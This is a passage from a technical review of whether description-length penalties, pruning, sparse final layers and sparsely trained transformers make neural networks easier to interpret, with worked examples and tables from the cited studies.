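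The hand-built LSTM has a large L2 penalty because it needs large weights to hold its gates open. This has little to do with information hidden in small weights. Lan and colleagues chose 127 because it is the largest number with seven binary digits, which suits the bit code. Replacing it with 20 would still keep the gates open to within about two parts in a billion and would reduce the L2 penalty roughly fortyfold, but the penalty would remain more than twenty times that of the trained network. The comparison in bits favours the hand-built network because its weights are mostly zeros and round numbers, whereas the trained weights are arbitrary decimals, which Lan and colleagues converted to fractions with denominators up to 1,000. Coarser rounding might have shortened the trained network's description without much effect on its predictions.

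Abudy and colleagues tested the objectives more directly. For six languages, they put a perfect network into the starting population, ran the genetic search under each objective, and measured how far the winning network's test score was from the theoretical optimum. When the objective had no penalty, they capped the network at three times the perfect network's length.

| Language | Perfect network (bits) | Winner by description length (bits) | Its gap (%) | Gap with L1 (%) | Gap with L2 (%) | Gap with no penalty (%) |
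|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Description length clearly does better than the other methods on most of these languages. L1 comes very close on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and when Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights and biases to change, all the methods came within 0.2% of the optimum on those two. But the test score counts each string in proportion to its true probability, so mistakes on long strings, which are rare, barely affect it.

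Abudy and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their conclusion that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations. On Dyck-2 and toy English, the search replaced a perfect network with a much shorter one that predicts about 2% worse. The shorter toy-English network gave zero probability to some symbols that do occur. It was still the right choice under the objective, because it saved 456 bits and fitted the training data slightly better. With more training data, the saving would count for less, because the network's length would stay the same while its prediction errors added up.

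They also started gradient descent from perfect networks for the three languages where that was possible. The networks drifted away from the perfect solution with or without a penalty. The penalties made the drift worse on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where the gap grew to 0.1% with no penalty, 0.9% with L1 and 2.1% with L2. These runs used one penalty strength and the weights moved only slightly, so they show which way training moves the weights but not where it would end up. Description length could not be included because it has no gradient. The claim that it works "independently of the optimization algorithm" therefore rests on two versions of the genetic search.

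### The search and the choice of code

Starting the search from a known solution tests the objective, but a learner normally has to find the solution itself. In the benchmark, the search failed on three of the six languages, and Lan and colleagues note that people had already built networks with shorter total descriptions than the ones it found. The search also takes a lot of computing. Each of Abudy and colleagues' genetic runs used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, or up to about 12,000 core-hours, to evolve networks that can be described in a few hundred bits. Their gradient runs took less than an hour on a personal computer.

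Optimisers can fail to find networks with short descriptions even when description length is made smooth, which gives them a gradient to follow. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed a smooth version for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, using an adaptive mixture of Gaussians much like Nowlan and Hinton's. On an algorithmic task, a hand-built network with a short description scored well and generalised strongly, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find any such solution. Shaw and colleagues also note that description-length penalties have not yet reliably improved generalisation in practice.

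The tasks also suit the method, because a grammar of two or three rules generates most of these languages, so a short exact solution is certain to exist. Toy English has one noun and three verbs, but nobody knows of a comparably short and exact rule for real English, or for telling promoters from other DNA. Abudy and colleagues think the same benefits could extend to transformers, but acknowledge that this is untested.

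Even where a short solution exists, its length depends on the code used to describe the network. For Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues let the search use units that multiply, round down, or take the remainder after division by three. One number can then store a whole sequence of open brackets as digits in base 3. Multiplying by three makes room for a new bracket, taking the remainder reads the latest one, and dividing and rounding down removes it. Each operation is a single short entry in this code, and the same solution would be much longer in a code that had to build the remainder out of ReLUs. When the benchmark allowed only linear, ReLU and tanh units, the search failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which Lan, Geyer and colleagues had solved with a wider choice of units. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the search, but the smaller set of functions may have made the solution longer as well as harder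 to find.

In theory, this freedom has a limited effect. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. Shaw and colleagues prove a similar result for codes that describe a model and then the data, but they caution that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. For a network of 139 bits and training data of about 1,500 bits, a constant of a few hundred bits could change which network has the shortest total description.

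Unlike Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights, the fraction code also uses extra bits for precision that a network doesn't need. Encoding a weight as 0.5001 takes 48 more bits than encoding it as 0.5, even if both values work equally well. This makes the code a worse measure of information but probably helps a reader, since it pushes the weights towards numbers that are easy to calculate with.

Prequential coding avoids having to choose a code for the weights. Sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrive, and the sender codes each new item using the current network's predictions. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, the model is never sent, so the total depends on the learning algorithm and not on a complexity penalty. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits spent while learning give an upper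 bound on a description length for the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights the algorithm tends to produce. This makes the choice of code less arbitrary, but weights that are typical of a training algorithm need not be few or round, the properties that made the counting network easy to check.

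## Pruned and sparse image classifiers

A genetic search that needs thousands of core-hours to evolve a counter is too slow to build a network that recognises photographs. Pruning is practical even with millions of weights because it starts from a large network that already works. It often causes little or no loss of accuracy, and the remaining network might also be easier to understand.

### Choosing which weights to delete

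The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero, as Han and colleagues did in Deep Compression. It assumes that a small weight has a small effect. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), instead estimate how much each deletion would raise the training error E. If the weights change by small amounts δuᵢ, the error changes by about

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ

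Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and the h's are second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. At the end of training the network is at a minimum of the error, so the slopes are zero and the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also drop the third sum, which amounts to assuming that the damage from several deletions is the total of the damage from each one alone. Deleting weight k changes it by −uₖ, so the estimated damage, called the weight's saliency, is

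sₖ = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

A network with 2,600 parameters has about 6.5 million second derivatives, but computing only the hₖₖ takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

Saliency and size can rank the same weights differently. For a unit that adds up its weighted inputs, if the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, the error's second derivative with respect to each weight is the average of that weight's squared input.

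| | Weight | Average squared input | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 16 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Magnitude pruning deletes weight A because it is smaller than weight B. Optimal Brain Damage deletes B, whose input is nearly always close to zero, and does a tenth as much damage as deleting A would.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the rule on a network for handwritten digits in which 2,578 free parameters controlled about 100,000 connections. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted rise in error was accurate for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, they could delete 1,500 parameters, or about 60%, and the error on training and test data hardly changed.

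Dropping the third sum can make the predicted damage wrong. Suppose two weights of 1 and −1 carry identical inputs with an average square of 1. Each has a saliency of 0.5, so the predicted damage from deleting both is 1. The actual damage is zero, because the two weights cancel. Hassibi and Stork criticise this omission in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), and their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the third sum.

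Le Cun and colleagues also used saliency to inspect an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters. They charted the parameters' saliencies and were surprised to find that large groups were expendable. They removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters, and the network then misclassified fewer test digits. The chart helped them identify a layer they could remove, but it didn't show what the other layers were computing.

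### Lottery tickets

Deleting most of the weights at once usually does more harm than iterative pruning, which alternates between deleting a few weights and retraining the rest. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 51% are left after three rounds, 17% after eight and 11% after ten.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, added a reset between rounds of pruning. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and returned every surviving weight to the random value it had before training, then trained the sparse network and repeated the cycle. They hypothesised that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that, trained on its own, can reach the same test accuracy in no more training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting values happen to suit training.

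| Network and task | Weights | Smallest share of weights that matches the full network | Largest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, digits | 266,000 | 3.6% | 0.3 points, with 13.5% left |
| Conv-2, small photographs | 4.3 million | about 2% | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
| Conv-4, small photographs | 2.4 million | about 2% | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
| Conv-6, small photographs | 1.7 million | about 2% | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |
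| Resnet-18, small photographs | 0.27 million | 11.8% | not given |
| VGG-19, small photographs | 20 million | 1.5% | not given |

Both the starting values and the pattern of connections matter. When Frankle and Carbin gave the sparse Lenets new random values, accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights were still in place. The result also depends on the training settings. Frankle and Carbin could not find winning tickets in the two deepest networks, Resnet-18 and VGG-19, at the usual learning rate unless they raised it gradually from zero. For Resnet-18, they also had to use a lower rate.

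Frankle and Carbin suggest that large networks might contain simpler representations, but they measured accuracy and training speed, not what the winning tickets compute. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) found that after several rounds of pruning and resetting, some units responded to recognisable concepts, such as colours, before any retraining. The surviving weights had been reset to their random starting values, so the pruning alone must have produced these responses.

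### Counting recognisable units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning makes the units of a fully trained network easier to interpret. They considered whether pruning might remove clutter that hides a simpler function, force the network to pack concepts together in fewer weights, or make no difference until it reduces accuracy.

To decide which units are recognisable, they used a method called network dissection. It needs a collection of images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the program

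1. records how strongly the unit responds at each place in each image;
2. marks the places where the response is among the strongest 0.5% for that unit;
3. divides the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with a given concept by the number that are either marked or labelled.

A unit counts as recognising a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.05, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose the marks cover 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 200 pixels have both. The ratio is 200/3,800, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector although 80% of its strongest responses are not on dogs.

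Frankle and Bau applied the method to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. In each round, they removed 20% of the weights and reset the others to their values from early in training, a variant of the lottery ticket procedure. They trained three such networks from different starting values and examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers.

Accuracy matched that of the full network until 16.8% of the weights were left. It was about one percentage point lower at 10% and fell more steeply after that. In all three networks, the number of recognisable units and the number of different concepts they recognised stayed about level down to 16.8%, then gradually declined. According to the paper's abstract, the decline starts when more than 90% of the weights have been removed, which is slightly later than in the main text's results. Frankle and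 Bau conclude that the weights unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability, and that removing them does not improve it.

With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally recognisable units were still recognisable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before. So a little over half of the original detectors kept their concept, even though the network had been retrained from an early stage each time.

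Network dissection measures what a unit responds to, but not how it computes that response. The computation is simpler in the pruned network because each unit has fewer inputs on average. But some units in the last layers of a ResNet-50 have 4,608 incoming weights, and if pruning affects all units equally, each of these still has about 770, far too many to follow by hand.

### Newer tests on images and language

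A study of another image classifier, GoogLeNet, by von Rad and Seuffert also found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and the interpretability of units. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, cite this result and report more mixed findings. They used heatmaps, which show the pixels that most influenced a prediction, and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the labelled object. For two ResNets, removing about 15% and 26% of the weights improved both accuracy and this overlap. For one of the two transformers, they found no amount of pruning that improved both. However, a heatmap that falls on the object is not necessarily more faithful. If a network identifies boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water.

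Pruning can also change which patterns a network relies on while barely changing its accuracy. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a small ResNet trained on ten classes. Its accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% after they removed 70% of its weights. For the class "parachute", the most important patterns in the full network were brightly coloured canopies against the sky. In the pruned network, most of the important patterns were mixed or irrelevant, including text and abstract textures. This seems to contradict Frankle and Bau, but Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and for only one class.

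Suwal and colleagues also found that pruning made heatmaps more faithful, judging by how much faster accuracy dropped when they removed the highlighted pixels. But Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that heavily pruned networks lose confidence when any pixels are removed, even in random order, so a faster drop may not mean a more faithful heatmap. On Zhang's measure, the advantage of removing pixels in the heatmap's order rather than a random order was 0.18 in a full network and 0.01 in one with 90% of its weights removed.

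Zhang's study is the most thorough recent one. It uses vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, and compares circuits instead of single units. Each circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the network's decisions about one class under mean ablation. Zhang pruned mainly with a rule called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. Like saliency, it would therefore delete weight B in the earlier example.

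| | Full network | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in an average class circuit | 15.0% | 15.6–15.8% | 15.8–15.9% |
| Weights in the circuit | 1 | about 1/3 | about 1/9 |
| How far the weights form separate groups (modularity gap) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

The circuits contain far fewer weights after pruning, but only because the whole network does. They contain slightly more nodes, which Zhang regards as the units a reader has to interpret. Having fewer weights per node does leave fewer connections to trace, but 15% of the network's 74,160 nodes is about 11,000, so the circuits are unreadable with or without pruning.

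Two controls make these results more convincing. To check that the circuits contain what each class depends on, Zhang pruned a network without retraining it and then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's circuit. Across 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage to the class, while restoring equally many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Zhang also retrained a full network without pruning it. Its units' ability to tell one class from the others fell from 0.853 to 0.773, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the retrained network with 70% of its weights removed, it was 0.791. Further training therefore caused the loss, which one would otherwise have blamed on pruning.

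Recent studies of language models mostly test whether existing interpretability tools still work after pruning. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that the damage to an existing autoencoder is limited by how much pruning changes the outputs it receives. Magnitude pruning, which ignores the inputs, does the most harm. They warn that an autoencoder can still reproduce a layer's outputs well overall when some of its features no longer respond to the right inputs.

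In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the full model. In Llama 3.2 1B with half the weights removed, 71% of features had a match after Wanda pruning and 51% after magnitude pruning. Rare features survived much more often than common ones, which Borobia and colleagues take as a sign that pruning preserves specialised information.

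Alternatively, features that rarely respond may match between the original and pruned models because training hardly changed them, if both autoencoders began with the same random values. Starting values strongly affect which features emerge, since two autoencoders trained on the same model from different values shared less than 4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues used one set of starting values as their reference for the comparisons with pruned models. The features that survived also had no more effect on the model's output than those that didn't.

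### A sparse last layer

A classifier such as ResNet-50 ends with a layer that computes a score for each of 1,000 classes. Each score is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers, called deep features, so the layer has about two million weights. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaces only this layer with a sparse one and leaves the features unchanged.

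They fit the new layer by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty called the elastic net:

λ [ ½(1 − α) Σᵢ βᵢ² + α Σᵢ |βᵢ| ]

The β's are the weights of the last layer, and α sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum is weight decay and the second is the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty's gradient stays the same size as a weight shrinks, so the penalty can keep the weight at exactly zero.

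For a linear prediction from a feature that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other features, the best weight is

β = sign(c) × max(|c| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

where c is the covariance between the feature and the target. With α = 0.5, the weights of a strong and a weak feature are:

| λ | Weight when c = 0.5 | Weight when c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

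The program starts with λ so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in steps and refits the layer each time. The resulting series of layers, from empty to dense, is called the elastic-net path. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer on the path whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, this layer used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048.

They also measured accuracy when each layer could use only the features with the largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text.

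| Task | Dense layer: all features (%) | Dense layer: top features only (%) | Sparse layer: all its features (%) | Sparse layer: top features only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |

Sparsity lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on three of these tasks and by about six on the fourth. The sparse and dense layers differ more in how much of their accuracy a few features account for. On film reviews, the top five features of the sparse layer account for all of its accuracy. The top five features of the dense layer do little better than guessing, so a person who read only those would get a misleading picture of the model.

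Wong and colleagues then showed online workers pictures of five features that a layer used for some class, together with their weights but not the name of the class. They asked the workers which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33%. Part of this gap comes from the sampling, because five features are a substantial share of the 20 to 30 in the sparse layer but a tiny share of the 2,048 in the dense one. This difference in size also matters in practice, since nobody can look through 2,048 features for every class.

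The sparse layers also helped to find faults. One comment classifier had been retrained to stop treating words for religions and other groups as signs of toxicity. Its sparse layer showed that it now treated them as signs that a comment was not toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74% of the time with the sparse layer and 62% of the time in the original model with its dense layer. This partly answers Craven's objection that explaining a specially trained network leaves the ordinary one unexplained, because the fault found in the sparse model was also present in the original.

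### Clear units and short lists

Frankle and Bau's finding is compatible with Wong and colleagues'. Frankle and Bau counted units that match a concept, while Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's behavior from a list of features. A sparse network can do as well as a dense one on the first measure and much better on the second.

Pruning for accuracy also does not push a network toward clear units. Magnitude pruning keeps large weights, and retraining then adjusts them to reduce classification errors. A unit that responds to both dogs and wheels can reduce errors as well as two separate units can, as long as later layers can distinguish the two cases. Zhang makes a similar point about circuits, noting that neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning accounts for which class a weight serves.

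The elastic net doesn't reward clarity either, and it leaves the features unchanged. But each weight it removes from the last layer leaves one fewer feature to inspect when explaining why the network chose a class. The features it keeps may also be somewhat clearer, since workers could name what activated them in 20% more cases than for the dense layer's features. Inspecting the last layer still doesn't show how the network computes these features. One feature for the class "quill" seems to detect a feather-like texture, but the weights that compute it are all as dense as before.

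A short list can have its own problems. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) reports that sparse last layers relied too heavily on a single concept, and that using few concepts per class did not mean using few overall. *QPM* (2025) gives every class the same number of features, because classes with fewer features made those features less general. According to *MonoQPM* (2026), QPM usually gives each class at most five features, all with a weight of 1. The features are then trained further while the assignments stay fixed, which pushes each feature towards something its classes have in common. The short list therefore also shapes the features, which it does not do in Wong and colleagues' method.

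Zhang suggests that sparsity may help more if a network is sparse from the start of training, because pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Frankle and Bau's experiment is some evidence against this. They retrained pruned networks from an early stage with most weights at zero, and the number of recognisable units did not rise. But the choice of which weights to keep came from a dense network, and counting units would not have shown whether the circuits had become smaller.

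## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Zhang suggested that sparsity may help more with understanding a network if the network is sparse during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained language models this way, in work published in November 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Whereas Frankle and Bau had counted recognisable units in pruned networks, Gao and colleagues counted how many connections a model needs for one simple behaviour. For three behaviours, they also worked out what the connections do.

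### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of a text. In most of these models the list has 2,048 numbers, and each place in it is called a residual channel. Each layer reads some of the channels and adds the result of its computation to the numbers already in channels of the same list, so a channel can carry information from an early layer to a much later one.

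Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. It scores each token by multiplying the query by that token's key, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and writes the result to the current token's channels. In most of these models, each query, key or value consists of 16 numbers, called attention channels. The MLP works on one token at a time. Its neurons are ordinary units that read from channels and write multiples of their output back to channels.

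In a dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an effort to build a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models learn to predict the next token of Python programs written by two versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion of the 35 billion tokens come from deliberately simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues hoped this code would make circuits easier to see in small models, but did not test whether it does.

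After each step of an ordinary optimiser, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The experimenter fixes the number of nonzero weights, known as L0, in advance, so training needs no penalty on L0 and no λ to tune for it. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on L0, which gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

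Suppose the program keeps two weights of a small matrix, 0.90 and −0.30. If the next update moves one of the other weights from 0 to 0.02, the program resets it to 0. That weight can replace the −0.30 only if a single update makes it the larger of the two in absolute value. A removed connection can therefore return, though not easily, whereas in Deep Compression a pruned connection never could. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not search the possible patterns of connections as efficiently as it could.

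The models start dense, and the fraction of nonzero weights, L0, falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. As L0 falls, the learning rate rises in proportion to 1/√L0. The increase reaches a factor of about 32 in the sparsest models, which end with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Without this increase, lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations, the values that nodes take on a given text, at each place in the network.

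One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, stays dense. It adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token, so the sparse weights do not have to store which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, which is more than the number of nonzero weights in the sparser models. It is still easy to read because each entry concerns only one token and one possible successor.

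### Finding a circuit with learned switches

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a Python snippet. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, since `.add` can follow a set and `+=` a string. In other tasks, the correct continuation is `in` after a `for` loop's variable, a colon in a `while` loop, or the right variable name in a line that swaps x and y.

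A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, the program learns an on-off switch for every node. Each switch depends on an adjustable number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise the program freezes it at its average over the training text. The same switches apply to every token of every example. The program adjusts them to minimise

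task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

This is the general cost function with circuit size as the complexity. The search for good settings starts with λ at 0.0001. At that value, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

A switch has no useful gradient, because moving τ from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing and moving it past zero changes the node all at once. The program therefore runs the model with real switches but computes the gradient as if each were a smooth S-shaped curve. Afterwards it adjusts the number of active nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. An even guess between the two answers gives a loss of 0.69.

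Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times for each combination of model and task, with different settings. Because pruned models were often badly calibrated, they also let the program rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs. They are unsure whether this correction is justified in general. Learning the switches produced much smaller circuits than a simpler method that keeps the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the loss.

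The method has a forerunner in work on grammar. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, wanted to know what the language model BERT had learned about sentences. The usual test trains a small extra network, a probe, to read off something like parts of speech from BERT's internal values, but a probe can learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues added only a simple output layer and otherwise did nothing but switch off parts of BERT. Their switches were random numbers between 0 and 1 with some chance of being exactly 0 or 1, and the penalty was the average probability that a switch was not 0. They compared the two methods on a trained BERT and on one with random weights:

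| Task | Trained BERT: switches | Trained BERT: probe | Random BERT: switches | Random BERT: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links between words | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names of people and places | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

A good test scores high on the trained model and low on the random one, and the switches do better than the probe on most of these comparisons. But with an output layer added, the switches also score 71.5 on parts of speech using the random model, which has learned nothing. Choosing which weights to switch off is itself a kind of learning, so finding a circuit that performs a task does not by itself prove that the full model performs it the same way.

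Cao and colleagues measured complexity in bits, counting one bit per switch. With one switch for each of BERT's 72 large matrices, 72 bits were enough for high accuracy on the first two tasks, whereas the probe's accuracy dropped steeply at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits are a short description only if you already have BERT, since each bit keeps or removes a matrix of about 590,000 weights. Gao and colleagues write that even with finer switches, the circuits this approach finds in dense models are too large for a person to interpret directly.

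### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting Python code. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges (geometric mean across tasks) at any target task loss. Freezing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. If 40 channels feed 40 neurons in a dense model, there are 1,600 edges between them. If only one connection in 16 exists, the same 80 nodes have 100 edges. A sixteenfold reduction in edges therefore does not by itself show that fewer nodes take part, and it is compatible with Zhang's finding that pruning image classifiers did not reduce the number of nodes. Still, 100 edges are much less work to trace than 1,600.

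Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total weights, including zeros. For a given total, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training for longer improved the predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

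Gao and colleagues give two reasons why width helps. The same number of connections, spread over more units, leaves fewer for each. A wider model also has more freedom in where to put its connections, and they express this freedom in bits. Saying which of N weights are nonzero takes roughly L0 × log N bits. The more exact formula, from counting the ways to choose the positions, gives the following figures for 1.9 million nonzero weights:

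| Total weights | Share that is nonzero | Bits per nonzero weight for its position | Bits for all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 million | 1 in 4 | 3.2 | 6 million |
| 119 million | 1 in 63 | 7.4 | 14 million |
| 1.9 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 | 22 million |

The values of the nonzero weights take the same number of bits in each row, so the widest model has the longest description. Judged by its weights alone, it is the most complicated of the three, but Gao and colleagues found that wider models have smaller circuits.

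Under the minimum description length principle, however, the bits needed to encode the model's errors also count. The widest model needs 16 million more bits for its weights than the narrowest. On a training text of 10 billion tokens, it offsets these if its errors take 0.0016 fewer bits per token. Total description length may therefore agree with circuit size, even though the length of the weights does not. The training rule minimises neither quantity, and the surviving weights need not be round or shared.

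### Closing a quotation

The first circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes strings, and it has few enough nodes and edges to list. The values below are round numbers that illustrate the mechanism, not the model's actual values. In this example, the text so far is `print("hello world`, and the model must choose between `")` and `')`.

| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Quote detector | Quote type | Share of attention |
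|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.999 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

At the start, one residual channel marks double quotes and another marks single quotes. A separate neuron in the first MLP reads each channel, and both neurons write to two further channels. Their contributions to the first have the same sign, so it detects a quote of either kind. Their contributions to the second have opposite signs, so it is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

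Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first of these channels as its key and the second as its value. The query is the same positive number at every token. In the example, the product of query and key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, so the softmax gives the opening quote an attention weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 3), or 0.999. The head therefore copies the value +1 almost unchanged to the last token, where it makes `")` the more likely continuation. If the opening quote were a single quote, the head would copy −1.

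The MLP's six nodes are the two channels it reads, its two neurons and the two channels it writes to. The attention head's six nodes are the two channels it reads, its query, key and value, and the one channel it writes to. Each neuron has one incoming edge and two outgoing edges. The head has one edge into the key, one into the value and one out of the value. The query needs no edge because a bias sets it to a constant. The total is 12 nodes and 9 edges. This count seems to leave out the weights that turn tokens into channels at the start and channels into predictions at the end.

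Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way in their task. They also looked at the nodes on the whole training text. The channel the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as an especially clean example, and some other nodes have additional meanings. Fixing the head's query at a constant everywhere raised the loss on the training text by about 18% as much as removing the query altogether. So the constant is a good simplification, but the query's variation matters slightly outside the task.

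Neither the query nor the key contains any information about position, so if a program has two opening quotes of different kinds, the circuit gives them equal attention and cannot tell which came last. OpenAI describes the head as finding the previous quote, but in a text with several quotes, the full model would need something beyond these nine edges to do that.

### Counting brackets by averaging

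A nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` ends with two closing brackets, which the model treats as a single token, while a flat list ends with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the circuit for choosing between these endings takes an average, rather than counting brackets the way the small recurrent network for aⁿbⁿ counts a's.

The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in an early layer adds these up to form its value. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends almost equally to every token so far. Its output is therefore the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens so far, times a constant. If this average exceeds a threshold, a later head makes the double bracket more likely.

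The threshold comes from an attention sink, an extra entry in the softmax that has a learned score but no value. If the sink's score is 10 and the only other score is 5, the sink takes more than 99% of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the other score is 15, the sink takes less than 1%. The average of the brackets sets the query, so a modest change in that average can switch the head from nearly off to nearly on.

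An average is a poor substitute for a count when the length varies. Suppose the threshold lies at 0.07:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |

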